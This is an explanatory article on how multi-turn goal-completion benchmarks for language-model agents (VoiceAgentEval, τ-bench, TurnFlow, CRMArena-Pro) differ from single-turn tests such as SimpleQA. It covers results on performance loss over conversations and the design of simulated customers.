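# Multi-turn goal-completion benchmarks for language-model agents, compared with single-turn question-answering tests

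## What the two kinds of test measure

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the model's performance. Most familiar benchmarks are single-turn tests, in which the model answers one complete prompt and a grader marks the answer. In a goal-completion benchmark, a language-model agent (a model with instructions and often tools for doing a job) talks to a simulated customer over many turns, where a turn is one message by one party. The score depends on whether the agent reached a stated goal, such as settling a complaint or booking an interview.

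### One question and one key

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual recall and a simple example of a single-turn test. One of its 4,326 questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the correct answer is Michio Sugeno. Each item ends after one reply, which another language model compares with the answer key and marks correct, incorrect or not attempted.

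The team allowed only questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Question writers could not simply ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. They had to ask for the city or the company. A second person then answered every question without seeing the writer's answer, and the team removed those on which the two disagreed. Even so, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

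Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed the SimpleQA questions and kept 1,000 for *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding date of a Colombian municipality), corrected answer keys, and set an accepted range for numerical answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is correct. People can therefore disagree about answers in a single-turn test too, but the disagreement is over a few words, and a better answer key usually settles it.

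### One phone call

VoiceAgentEval, a benchmark from October 2025 that first went by the name OutboundEval, tests agents on outbound calls, the calls a business makes to its customers. In one of its scenarios a man named Zhang Qiang has complained to Changjiang Bank that 200 yuan disappeared from his account without explanation. The agent plays Li Ming, a customer service representative, and has to ring him back. The task description lays down eight steps, with model wording and a time for each:

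1. **Identity and opening (1–2 minutes).** Ask for Zhang Qiang, give name, bank and employee number, mention the complaint and check that he has time to talk.
2. **First trust (30 seconds–1 minute).** Apologise, and tell him that the bank's leadership has assigned his case to Li Ming personally.
3. **Collecting details (3–5 minutes).** Find out when he noticed the deduction, on which card and during what transaction, what trouble it caused him, and what he wants the bank to do.
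4. **Preliminary judgment (1–2 minutes).** Suggest what kind of fee it might be, promise to check the records, and accept responsibility if the bank made the mistake.
5. **Solution (2–3 minutes).** Offer to freeze the deduction, finish an investigation within three business days, and refund the money with interest if the bank was wrong.
6. **Confirmation with identity check (2–3 minutes).** Ask whether the plan satisfies him, then take the last four digits of his ID card and his registered mobile number.
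7. **Follow-up (1–2 minutes).** Agree on a call before 10 the next morning and give him a direct line and an email address.
8. **Closing (30 seconds–1 minute).** Confirm that work starts at once, and thank him.

The times add up to between 11 and 19 minutes, although the opening line asks the customer for five to ten.

The benchmark's designers print one sample run of this call, which lasts 21 turns. The customer, Zhang Qiang, is curt from the start. He dismisses the agent's apology and asks what the 200 yuan was for. He says he noticed the deduction on the morning of January 1, on a card ending in 3333, and asks why the bank can't find this in its own system. The agent promises to finish investigating within three working days and to update him daily. Zhang replies that the bank told him the same thing last time and nobody called. The agent then offers a direct number, an email address and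 a written record of every step. When Zhang presses on whether the bank was at fault, the agent says that early findings point to an automatic deduction and promises a full refund with interest if the bank made a mistake. Zhang agrees to wait for the next day's call but warns that he will be less polite if it goes wrong again.

The agent partly succeeded. It calmed the customer and got them to accept a plan, which is a good part of what the bank wanted. But the scenario's stated objective also includes clarifying the reason for the deduction, and the agent only guessed at it. It also never asked for the ID digits or the registered mobile number in step six, and it promised a direct number without giving one. No single reply contains a plain error such as a wrong name, so a grader can find these gaps only by checking the whole transcript against the procedure.

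### What a goal-completion benchmark needs

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines a multi-turn task as x = (g, s₀, V), where g describes the user's goal, s₀ is the initial state of the environment (such as the contents of a customer database), and V is a validator, a function that takes the final state and returns a verdict on whether the goals were met. A SimpleQA item has a prompt instead of a goal, an answer key instead of a validator, and no environment. The formula leaves some parts of the test implicit, and most of the design decisions concern those parts.

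In the bank call, the goal is the bank's, and the agent knows it from the start. The customer has his own goal of getting his money back. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of retail and airline customer service from the company Sierra, the goal is instead the customer's, and the agent has to find out what it is through conversation.

Besides a goal, the agent has a procedure to follow, such as the eight steps, or a policy. τ-bench's policy documents set out what the agent may do for a customer, and they can forbid what the customer asks for. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, and the agent does well if it refuses and proposes to cancel and rebook. A factual question has no comparable constraint, because a correct answer is what the questioner asked for.

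The simulated user is a language model that plays the customer from a written profile, or persona, and reacts to what the agent says. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the simulator reads the agent's visible reply and writes its next message in response. It can't see the agent's private reasoning, its tool calls or the database, much as a real customer couldn't. Some multi-turn tests have no user that reacts. *Think Before You Act* (2026) compares agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions. BFCL's 800 multi-turn entries use fixed user messages, so the third request is worded the same way whatever the agent did with the second.

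Removing the reacting user from a test shows how much that user contributes. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, did this by answering every message after the opening request with a reply that the user was unavailable. It reports that performance fell significantly across models. The agents had been getting something they needed from the conversation that was not in the opening request.

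A single-turn test ends when the model answers, but a multi-turn benchmark needs a rule for who ends the conversation, and these rules differ. In τ-bench, the simulated customer ends it by sending a stop signal. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents the business-workflow benchmark Thinkingbox, leaves this to the agent and cuts off any run after 10 simulated-user follow-ups without a signal. VoiceAgentEval gives its personas conditions for hanging up, such as the agent dodging a core question twice in a row. These rules affect what a test can detect, since an agent that exasperates people can lose the call in VoiceAgentEval but not in Thinkingbox, where the customer can't end the conversation.

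Last comes a grader that can deal with the dialogue as a whole, or with whatever the dialogue left behind.

### From an answer to a dialogue

The unit of scoring changes along with the grader. SimpleQA scores an answer of a few words, while a goal-completion benchmark scores the entire run, so all 21 turns of the bank call count towards one result. In their survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring the whole run is unavoidable once a conversation contains several connected tasks. They point out that an agent can answer every question correctly and still fail overall because its replies are confusing or inconsistent with one another.

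Test writers also can't write the answer key in advance as a list of right replies. What the agent says in turn 4 affects what the customer says in turn 5, so nobody knows beforehand what turn 6 will have to answer. Language models also sample their words with some randomness, so the same agent and persona will produce a different conversation on a second run. For example, Zhang Qiang might give his card number unprompted in his first sentence, in which case the agent would be right to skip the question about the card.

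A case from τ-bench shows how conversations can vary and still be clearly scored as pass or fail. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both sums. The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its questions however it likes. It passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and both figures appear in its messages. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible under the policy, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find leftover ambiguities. Wei and colleagues similarly required each SimpleQA question to have only one right answer.

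The bank call has no database to inspect, and a program cannot look up whether the agent has managed to "restore customer trust". VoiceAgentEval therefore checks the transcript of the whole call against a list of steps, which different wordings can satisfy and which includes branches for calls that take an unusual course. To assess the quality of the conversation, its grader, a language model, marks the agent's replies one at a time, because the designers found that a grader becomes less accurate when it has too many things to judge at once.

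### VoiceAgentEval's purpose and size

VoiceAgentEval belongs to xbench, a series of agent benchmarks from the investment firm HSG. In *xbench*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (June 2025) explained the principle behind the series, which is that tests should come from the daily work of a profession, with practitioners defining the tasks. Most benchmarks instead start from an ability that models lack. For recruitment, they sorted a headhunter's duties by whether AI could perform them and whether anyone could score the result. They judged cold calls to gather information feasible for AI but impossible to evaluate, because there was no automated way to test a live conversation, though they suggested that simulation might make some tasks of this sort testable. VoiceAgentEval, which followed four months later, tries to do this. Its designers also drew on problems from the business of Meituan, a Chinese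 delivery and local-services company.

The benchmark covers six domains with five sub-scenarios in each.

| Domain | Sub-scenarios |
|---|---|
| Customer service and support | Bank complaint; online return or exchange; technical support sales; appliance repair booking; telecom satisfaction survey |
| Sales and marketing | Gym membership; cloud services; procurement system; online course renewal; office software |
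| Human resources | Recruitment outreach; background check; interview scheduling; onboarding; staff training |
| Finance and risk control | Credit card collection; loan application check; account security alert; loan collection; renewal of a financial product |
| Research and information collection | Public health survey; update of bank customer details; smart home user experience; smart home market research; brand awareness |
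| Proactive care and notification | Surgery appointment; delivery update with a sales offer; membership expiry; bank maintenance notice; birthday greeting |

Each sub-scenario has five personas, which makes 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 test cases. Sending a birthday greeting and collecting an overdue loan have the same number of test cases.

The benchmark's stated objectives are to test task execution, interaction experience and generalisation. For task execution, the task-flow compliance (TFC) score measures how fully, and in what order, the agent carried out the procedure. General Interaction Capability (GIC) measures how well the agent conversed, whatever the task, and the spread of domains tests generalisation. The designers ran 12 models, including ByteDance's doubao-1.5-32k, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is now more dated than the design. Despite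 the benchmark's name, this comparison covers the text of the conversations. Speech has its own measures, such as the word error rate of the transcription and how long the agent takes to stop talking when a customer interrupts.

### From dialogue corpora to simulated callers

Researchers were scoring dialogues against goals before language-model agents existed. Those working on task-oriented dialogue built corpora such as MultiWOZ (2018), which contains written conversations about hotel bookings, train bookings and similar tasks, and tested systems on these existing exchanges. Yao and colleagues note that the interactive tests of the time used rule-based user simulators or crowdworkers. Then language models became good enough to play the customer. FlowBench (2024), reviewed by Zhang, Dai and colleagues in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), used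 GPT-4 for this, and τ-bench came out the same year with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. τ²-bench (2025) added a telecom domain in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the customer also has tools, as in technical support. In October 2025, VoiceAgentEval had the agent call the customer instead. Much of the work since then has focused on speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) moved 278 of the τ²-bench tasks to spoken calls with background noise and interruptions. ServiceNow's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026) measured both accuracy and conversational experience, much as VoiceAgentEval had, and *τ-Multilingual* (2026) extended the τ family to more languages. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues), published in November 2026, uses text and covers everyday matters rather than customer service. Its 490 scenarios include travel plans and household purchases,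 and the simulated user still responds to what the model says.

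## Why good single answers do not add up to a completed goal

A model can answer almost every question correctly when each is asked separately and still fail to settle a customer's complaint. In a conversation, the facts arrive in pieces, the agent has to work with whatever it said earlier, and its replies affect what the customer says next. Single-turn tests don't include these conditions. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured the effect of these differences by giving models the same tasks in one message and over a conversation.

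### How a conversation goes wrong

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, use a school maths problem that asks how long a boy called Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given all the facts at once can work out that Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the facts come one at a time and the melting comes last, a model that answers as soon as it has the 20 an hour and the 60 will say three hours. That answer is reasonable given the facts so far, but the next message makes it wrong.

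The wrong answer then stays in the conversation. A language model reads the whole conversation, including its own messages, before writing each reply, so "three hours" is now part of its input. Huang, Choshen and colleagues found cases like this in real chat logs (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 2026). One user asked for code based on UMAP, a data-mapping method, and later wanted to use t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from its old code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its input, the model wrote the new code correctly. The researchers call this problem context pollution.

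The agent's replies also change the customer's next message. If the bank's agent asks Zhang Qiang which card the charge was on, he'll talk about the card. If it apologises for the third time, he'll probably complain about the apology, and the agent will be no closer to finding the 200 yuan. In a single-turn test, the model's answer to question 11 has no effect on question 12.

Some long chats are less fragile than this. Huang, Choshen and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of follow-up messages in real conversations make sense on their own, and replies were often just as good when the model saw only one-sentence summaries of its earlier replies. Mistakes probably do more harm in business calls than in the average chat, because everything in a call concerns one case.

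### The arithmetic of compounding

People often attribute failure on long tasks to compounding errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and needs all n steps, it finishes with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of steps right would therefore finish about 67% of 20-step tasks (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and one that gets 95% right would finish only about 36%.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody can repair them, but conversations often break both assumptions. If the agent or the customer catches and fixes half of the mistakes, the effective success rate per step is 99%, and the agent finishes 82% of its calls. If they fix nine mistakes in ten, it finishes 96%.

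Correlation between errors makes a similar difference. An agent might make no mistakes with nine customers out of ten but get 20% of the steps wrong with the tenth, who keeps changing the subject. Its average error rate is still 2% per step, but it finishes about 90% of its calls because all the errors fall in the other 10%.

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed each of 542 short Python tasks with seven more requests, such as adding input checks or storing earlier results. They reran the original tests after every request. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation. The main type of failure was new code that conflicted with an earlier requirement.

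The team then added an automatic check. If a new version broke the earlier tests, the model went back to the last working version and got one more try. This raised the quality of the final code from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 31.6% to 47.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A phone agent has no test suite to run, but it can make a similar check by reading a plan back to the customer and asking whether it's right.

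The more serious problem with the formula is that the 98% may be too high for a conversation. If it comes from a single-turn test, it measures how well the model answers a complete question with no conversation history. The model may do worse on the same question in the middle of a conversation.

### One instruction in pieces

Laban and Hayashi tested this directly by splitting each of 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks into pieces they call shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later shard adds one fact or condition. Jay's problem became five shards, starting with the question of how long he needs before the snowball fight. GPT-4o generated the splits, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

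There were six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving maths problems, writing a caption for a table of data, and summarising about twenty documents. The main experiment had three conditions:

- **FULL:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **CONCAT:** the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
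- **SHARDED:** the model gets at most one shard per user message.

In the SHARDED condition, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had all the shards, and at each turn it chose the one that best fitted the conversation and phrased it naturally. The tested model got no warning that more details were coming. Whenever it proposed a complete answer, a program scored it, and the conversation ended once an answer was correct or the shards ran out. SHARDED therefore allowed the model several attempts, compared with one in FULL, which should have raised its SHARDED score. The team read several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors had hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

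They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, which made more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task in SHARDED than in FULL, and the average loss was 39% of the FULL score. The results for GPT-4.1, whose overall loss was close to this average, show how much it varied by task:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
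| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

CONCAT tests whether splitting and rewording the instructions lost information or made them harder to understand. On average, models kept 95.1% of their FULL score in CONCAT, so they could nearly always work from the shards when the shards arrived together. The smallest models lost more, about 8% to 14%, so rewording does explain some of their drop. The rest of the loss comes from spreading the shards over several messages. CONCAT doesn't isolate the cause of that loss, which could be the gaps in what the model knows early on, the model's own earlier answers, or the number of messages.

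The transcripts suggest that scores fell partly because models tended to offer complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and hold on to those assumptions when new facts came in. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to the ones in between. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. Most of the drop came from greater variation between runs of the same task, since the best runs were only somewhat worse.

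In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 instructions in several ways, into two to eight shards. The performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already dropped with two shards, and finer splits made little difference. Under the compounding formula, the loss should grow with every message, and two steps at 98% each should lower the success rate by only about 4%. The results look more like a single large drop caused by starting with an incomplete request.

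### Newer models

All 15 of those models are now old. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, using the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They also put the shards into a logical order, because the original setup could introduce a condition before the thing it applied to. Scores still fell, so the order of the facts can't be the main cause.

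Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used all six tasks and some later models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points between FULL and SHARDED, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and GPT-4o lost 19.3. That is modest progress for two years. Grok had the best FULL score but not the smallest loss, so the single-turn ranking would have been a poor guide to which model loses the least in a conversation.

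The most encouraging result comes from question answering with document search. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that need facts from several documents and turned each into a series of clues. For example, a user might say that a show's creator also voices Glenn Quagmire, leaving the system to identify the creator. They tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven search methods and with no search. Scores, which measured word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 11.7% on average when the search query included all the user's messages so far.

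Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.7 points lower in conversation than on complete questions, on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the model with the highest score, dropped 5.4 points. Llama-3.3-70B led Gemma by 5.1 points on complete questions but only matched it in conversation. So a model can do nearly as well in conversation, at least when the answer is a short fact. However, Gemma's answers varied nearly twice as much between runs in conversation as on complete questions, a loss of consistency that its average score doesn't show.

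Handa and Azad also used CONCAT to separate the loss into two parts. With BM25, an old search method that matches words, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered the score by 11.7 points. Spreading the clues over a conversation raised it by 5.2, apparently because the system got to search again after each clue. With HippoRAG, a method that first picks out the names in a question, rewording lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and the conversation lowered it by another 3.4. Two systems can therefore lose similar amounts for different reasons, and a builder who knew only the total loss might fix the wrong problem.

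In real conversations, people also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models on conversations of three to seven user messages in which the user revised the request. Models lost up to about 30% of their score on the equivalent single-turn problem. The model has to detect the new request and drop the old one, which plain sharding never requires.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These figures deserve less weight than the sharding results, because a patient's second question may be harder than the first.

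### How much the model's own replies matter

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's earlier replies. They took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The user's messages stayed the same. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

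Over all tasks and models, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, which is small compared with the losses from sharding. Scores for function calls rose by 22.3 points, however, while scores for Python functions fell by 13.3. This is probably because a model writing code builds on its earlier draft, whereas it can put together a function call from the user's messages alone.

Some of the failures could have been rescued by chance on a second try. To check this, the team reran 40 selected conversations using Qwen3-14B, with and without the edits. The edited versions scored 35.8 points higher, so chance doesn't explain the gain, at least for that model.

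They then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such change improved the result, but 57.6% of the individual changes made no difference. A few replies mattered a great deal, and how close a reply was to the end of the conversation was almost no help in predicting whether it was one of them. This is another reason to distrust the compounding formula, which treats every step as equally able to make the task fail.

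### Why a fixed transcript is a poor substitute

Because Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed, they couldn't see how a different reply would have changed what the user said next. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues released TurnFlow, a benchmark built around a user who reacts. Each of its 490 scenarios contains facts and constraints revealed in stages, a final request, and a list of what the last reply must or must not contain.

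In one scenario, a beginner wants an Excel sheet to track inventory, then asks to add barcode scanning, a link to the Square payment system, live syncing between several locations, supplier automation and demand forecasts. Each request is easy enough to help with on its own, but together they amount to a large software project. When the user asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months, a good reply points out the project's size and explains that the timeline won't work. The tested model identified the complexity but wrote a plan anyway, and failed.

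The nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios. The best, Kimi-K3, passed 292. Models did far better at tracking stated constraints than at detecting that a plan no longer made sense.

To find out whether the failed scenarios were too hard, Chen and colleagues took cases that a model failed consistently and put all the user's facts, constraints and the final request into one prompt. A substantial share of the failures disappeared. Cases that the model had passed consistently mostly stayed passes, so the single prompt wasn't changing verdicts at random. The models could identify the inventory project as too big when one prompt contained all its parts, but in the conversation they had already agreed to most of those parts.

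The team tested simple fixes on 200 scenarios: prompts that told the model to keep track of the user's requirements, summaries of the conversation so far, and a chance for the model to correct its own reply. Some helped particular models by up to 7.3%, but none raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tested a common shortcut, which is to take a finished dialogue and score only how a new model responds to it. They picked cases in which one model had passed in its own live conversation and another had failed, and gave one model the other's dialogue:

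| What the model got | Failing model now passed | Passing model now failed | Verdict changed with the model's own old dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The other model's whole dialogue, up to the last reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

A model tested on a fixed transcript has to continue from replies it might never have given. For example, if the earlier model already warned the user that the project was getting too big, the new model only has to repeat the warning, but if the earlier model planned every addition without objection, the new one has to contradict all of that in one reply. The score therefore partly measures the model that wrote the earlier replies. A fixed transcript also can't show whether the new model would have got the conversation to that point.

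Averages can hide this problem. On one set of 200 cases, models passed 36.5% in live conversations, 35.0% with replayed user messages, and 32.5% when they wrote only the last reply. These rates are close enough that the shortcut could easily look harmless. The 45.8% to 62.5% figures come from cases where two models already disagreed, so they don't mean that half of all verdicts would change. But a benchmark that compares models depends on those cases.

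### A test with business tasks

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn performance on office work. Its 19 tasks use a simulated Salesforce customer database and include routing support cases and checking price quotes against company rules. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user starts with an incomplete request and supplies the missing details bit by bit. It reports that leading agents succeed on about 58% of tasks in a single turn and about 35% over several turns.

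Both figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they come from different halves of the benchmark. The 58% is for a company that sells to consumers, and the 35% is for one that sells to other businesses. The model's score fell from 58.3% to 30.0% for the first company and from 54.1% to 35.1% for the second. Weak models had lower scores to begin with, so they had less room to fall. GPT-4o-mini went from 21.3% to 19.3% on the business-to-business tasks.

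The team read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations. In nine, the agent never collected all the information it needed, and the simulated user made a mistake in only one. Better agents also tended to ask more clarifying questions.

There are few newer results on the same tasks. *CRMWeaver* (2025) added Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, but took its OpenAI and Gemini figures from the original paper. The abstract of the journal version by Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) still gives 58% and 35%. On *CRM-Agent-Bench*, an October 2026 test of similar work, most of the newer models complete between 76% and 84% of 555 tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 83.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 82.7%. Current agents are clearly much better at this kind of work, but the tasks may also be easier, since even GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, old model, completes 64.3%. These scores have no single-turn counterpart, so they can't show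 whether the gap has closed.

### Missing information or too many messages?

Nine failures out of 20 for lack of information suggest an objection to this whole line of research. Perhaps conversations do no harm in themselves, and models fail because the user hasn't told them enough. Liu and colleagues make this case. They write the chance of a reply R, given the conversation so far C, as a sum over the things the user might want, I:

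P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model does the task once it knows what the user wants, and the second is how well it works out what the user wants. The researchers argue that only the second gets worse in a conversation, and that bigger models won't help because no model can recover facts that the user left out.

In one experiment, a second model read the conversation and rewrote it as one clear request, following rules drawn from a few earlier failures. The tested model then answered that request. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%. A tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

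This experiment supports their explanation less well than it might seem. By the end of a SHARDED conversation the user has revealed everything, and the rewriting model can only have worked from what was there. The rewritten request also left out the model's earlier replies, which one of the rules told the rewriting model to ignore. So the gain could have come from a clearer request, the removal of those replies, or both.

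Laban and Hayashi ran a test that separates these better. At the end of a SHARDED conversation, they restated all the shards in one last message and gave the model a final try. The model then had the same list as in CONCAT, and the only difference was the conversation before it. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 59.1% without the restatement and 90.9% in CONCAT. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5%, compared with 50.4% and 84.4%. About half of the loss therefore remained even after all the facts were restated. Handa and Azad found something similar with search. Even when the system found every document it needed in both conditions, it scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation.

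The number of messages doesn't explain the loss either. Laban and Hayashi also had models translate a German document two sentences at a time, and the scores were about as good as for the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Models seem to do worse when later facts invalidate their earlier work, and part of the loss remains after they have all the facts.

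The objection matters less for a goal-completion benchmark than for a theory of why models fail. Customers do leave out information, and asking for it is part of the agent's job. A test that gave the agent every fact at the start would not reveal the fault that caused nine of those 20 failures.

### What single-turn tests still do better

Single-turn tests are much cheaper than multi-turn ones. A SimpleQA item needs one short reply and one grading call, while a conversation needs a reply for every turn and a second model to play the customer. Running the 555 tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* once costs about $191 with Claude Opus 5, excluding the simulated customer. Handa and Azad limited their use of commercial models because testing every combination would have cost too much. A team that changes its agent every day can afford a single-turn test after each change but may be able to afford full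 conversations only before a release.

Single-turn tests also have exact answer keys. A grader can mark a wrong longitude for Lilongwe without having to decide, as in a multi-turn test, whether the customer was unreasonable or the simulated user forgot its instructions.

Single-turn tests can also isolate one skill. If an agent fails on a call about a loan, it may not have known the rule, may not have asked for the account number, or may have annoyed the customer. Asking it directly about the rule shows within seconds whether it knew the rule. Research on conversations also depends on single-turn tests. Laban and Hayashi could measure a loss in performance only because they had FULL and CONCAT scores for comparison, and Chen and colleagues needed a single prompt to show that their scenarios weren't simply too hard.

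## The simulated customer

A goal-completion benchmark has to simulate a customer, which a single-turn test doesn't need. If the simulated customer is more patient or forthcoming than real ones, every agent scores too high, and readers can't detect the problem from the transcripts. In 2026, several teams checked for this problem by having people play the customer and comparing the results with those from the simulation.

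### Writing a persona

For each test case, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentEval*, prepared a document in two halves. One half instructs the agent. It contains the agent's role, its task in one sentence, what the business already knows about the customer, the procedure with model wording, answers to common questions, and rules for ending the call. The other half describes the customer. For a call that recruits delivery riders, its fields might look like this:

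| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who they are | A 21-year-old college student |
| Current situation | Has browsed job sites and wants part-time work |
| Knowledge | Knows what riders do but not how their pay works |
| Personality | Cautious |
| Style | Uses short sentences and tends to digress |
| Motivation | Worries about being deceived |
| Must-ask question | "How much per order?" |
| Preset obstacle | "Hmm, maybe next month," when the agent wants a phone number |
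| Emotional triggers | Reacts badly to mechanical speech and well to key information offered unprompted |
| Condition for cooperating | Gives the number once the agent has answered all the core questions well |
| Condition for hanging up | The agent avoids a core question twice in a row |

The first six fields mostly affect how the customer talks, while the last five test the agent. The must-ask question checks whether the agent can explain the job, and the obstacle checks whether it can handle hesitation. The condition for cooperating prevents the agent from reaching its goal just by asking. If the agent asks for the phone number before explaining the pay, the student shouldn't give it.

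Xu and colleagues then made the personas less tidy. They added memory lapses, biases, distractions and circumstances that affect the customer's mood. They also included examples of good and bad phrasing, to keep the model from sounding like an AI. Finally, they wrote each of the 30 base personas, which all go back to five real dialogues, in five versions:

- **Cooperative:** friendly, clear about what they need, and quick to decide.
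- **Analytical:** calm, wants information, and decides after weighing it.
- **Hesitant:** passive and vague, keeps asking for confirmation, and decides slowly.
- **Resistant:** impatient, avoids talking, and tends to refuse outright.
- **Efficient:** even-tempered and wants a result fast.

Every sub-scenario has one customer of each type, so a fifth of its customers are resistant. This equal split makes the results easy to compare, but it isn't an estimate of how common each type is among real customers.

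GPT-4.1 plays all 150 customers. It gets the conditions as text and has to judge when one applies. In the bank call, Zhang Qiang asked twice what the 200 yuan was for. The agent first apologised and then said it was investigating. A customer with the student's hang-up condition could reasonably have hung up then, but Zhang supplied his card number and the call went on for another 14 turns. His profile may have called for more patience, or GPT-4.1 may have been too accommodating.

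GPT-4.1 is also one of the 12 models tested. It came second, scoring 0.8818 against 0.8881 for doubao-1.5-32k. An agent might do better with a copy of itself as the customer, since both would tend to phrase and interpret things the same way. Even a small advantage would matter when the top two scores differ by 0.0063, but its size is unknown because Xu and colleagues report no run with a different model as the customer.

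### Three ways to control the customer

A persona in a prompt leaves the model to decide what the customer does next. Chen and colleagues compared this free-prompt method with two others for TurnFlow. In the second method, the designer fixes in advance what the user does and reveals in each turn, and the model only puts it into words. The third is their own simulator, BRIDGE, which works in three steps:

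1. **Read.** A model reads the agent's last reply and lists what the agent did and asked, which criteria it met, what information is still missing and how tense the conversation is.
2. **Decide.** Fixed rules, in order of priority, choose the user's next move. The user might correct the agent, supply a fact, point out a contradiction, add a harder constraint or close the topic.
3. **Word.** A model writes the message in the persona's voice.

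The second step uses no language model, so two agents whose replies have the same effect on the scenario get the same kind of response, however they word their replies.

The simulated user's behavior must be controlled because straying from the scenario can invalidate the test. In TurnFlow's inventory scenario, the requests have to come one by one. If the simulated user lists them all at the start, or thanks the agent and leaves after the barcode question, the agent never faces the gradually growing set of requests that the scenario is meant to test.

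Chen and colleagues ran each method on the same 40 scenarios, using the same agent and the same model for every simulated user. They checked the conversations by hand. A conversation passed only if the user made the final request at the right point, disclosed every critical fact, and didn't give away the answer, contradict earlier messages or drift from the premise.

| Type of scenario | Free prompt | Preassigned actions | BRIDGE |
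|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking several constraints | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| A request that keeps growing | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Constraints that collide | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| A hard rule against a preference | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| A plan that no longer makes sense | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| **All** | **3 of 40** | **14 of 40** | **35 of 40** |

Simulated users given a free prompt often ended the conversation early or let side issues crowd out the final request. Those given preassigned actions sometimes left out a key fact or revealed the answer too soon.

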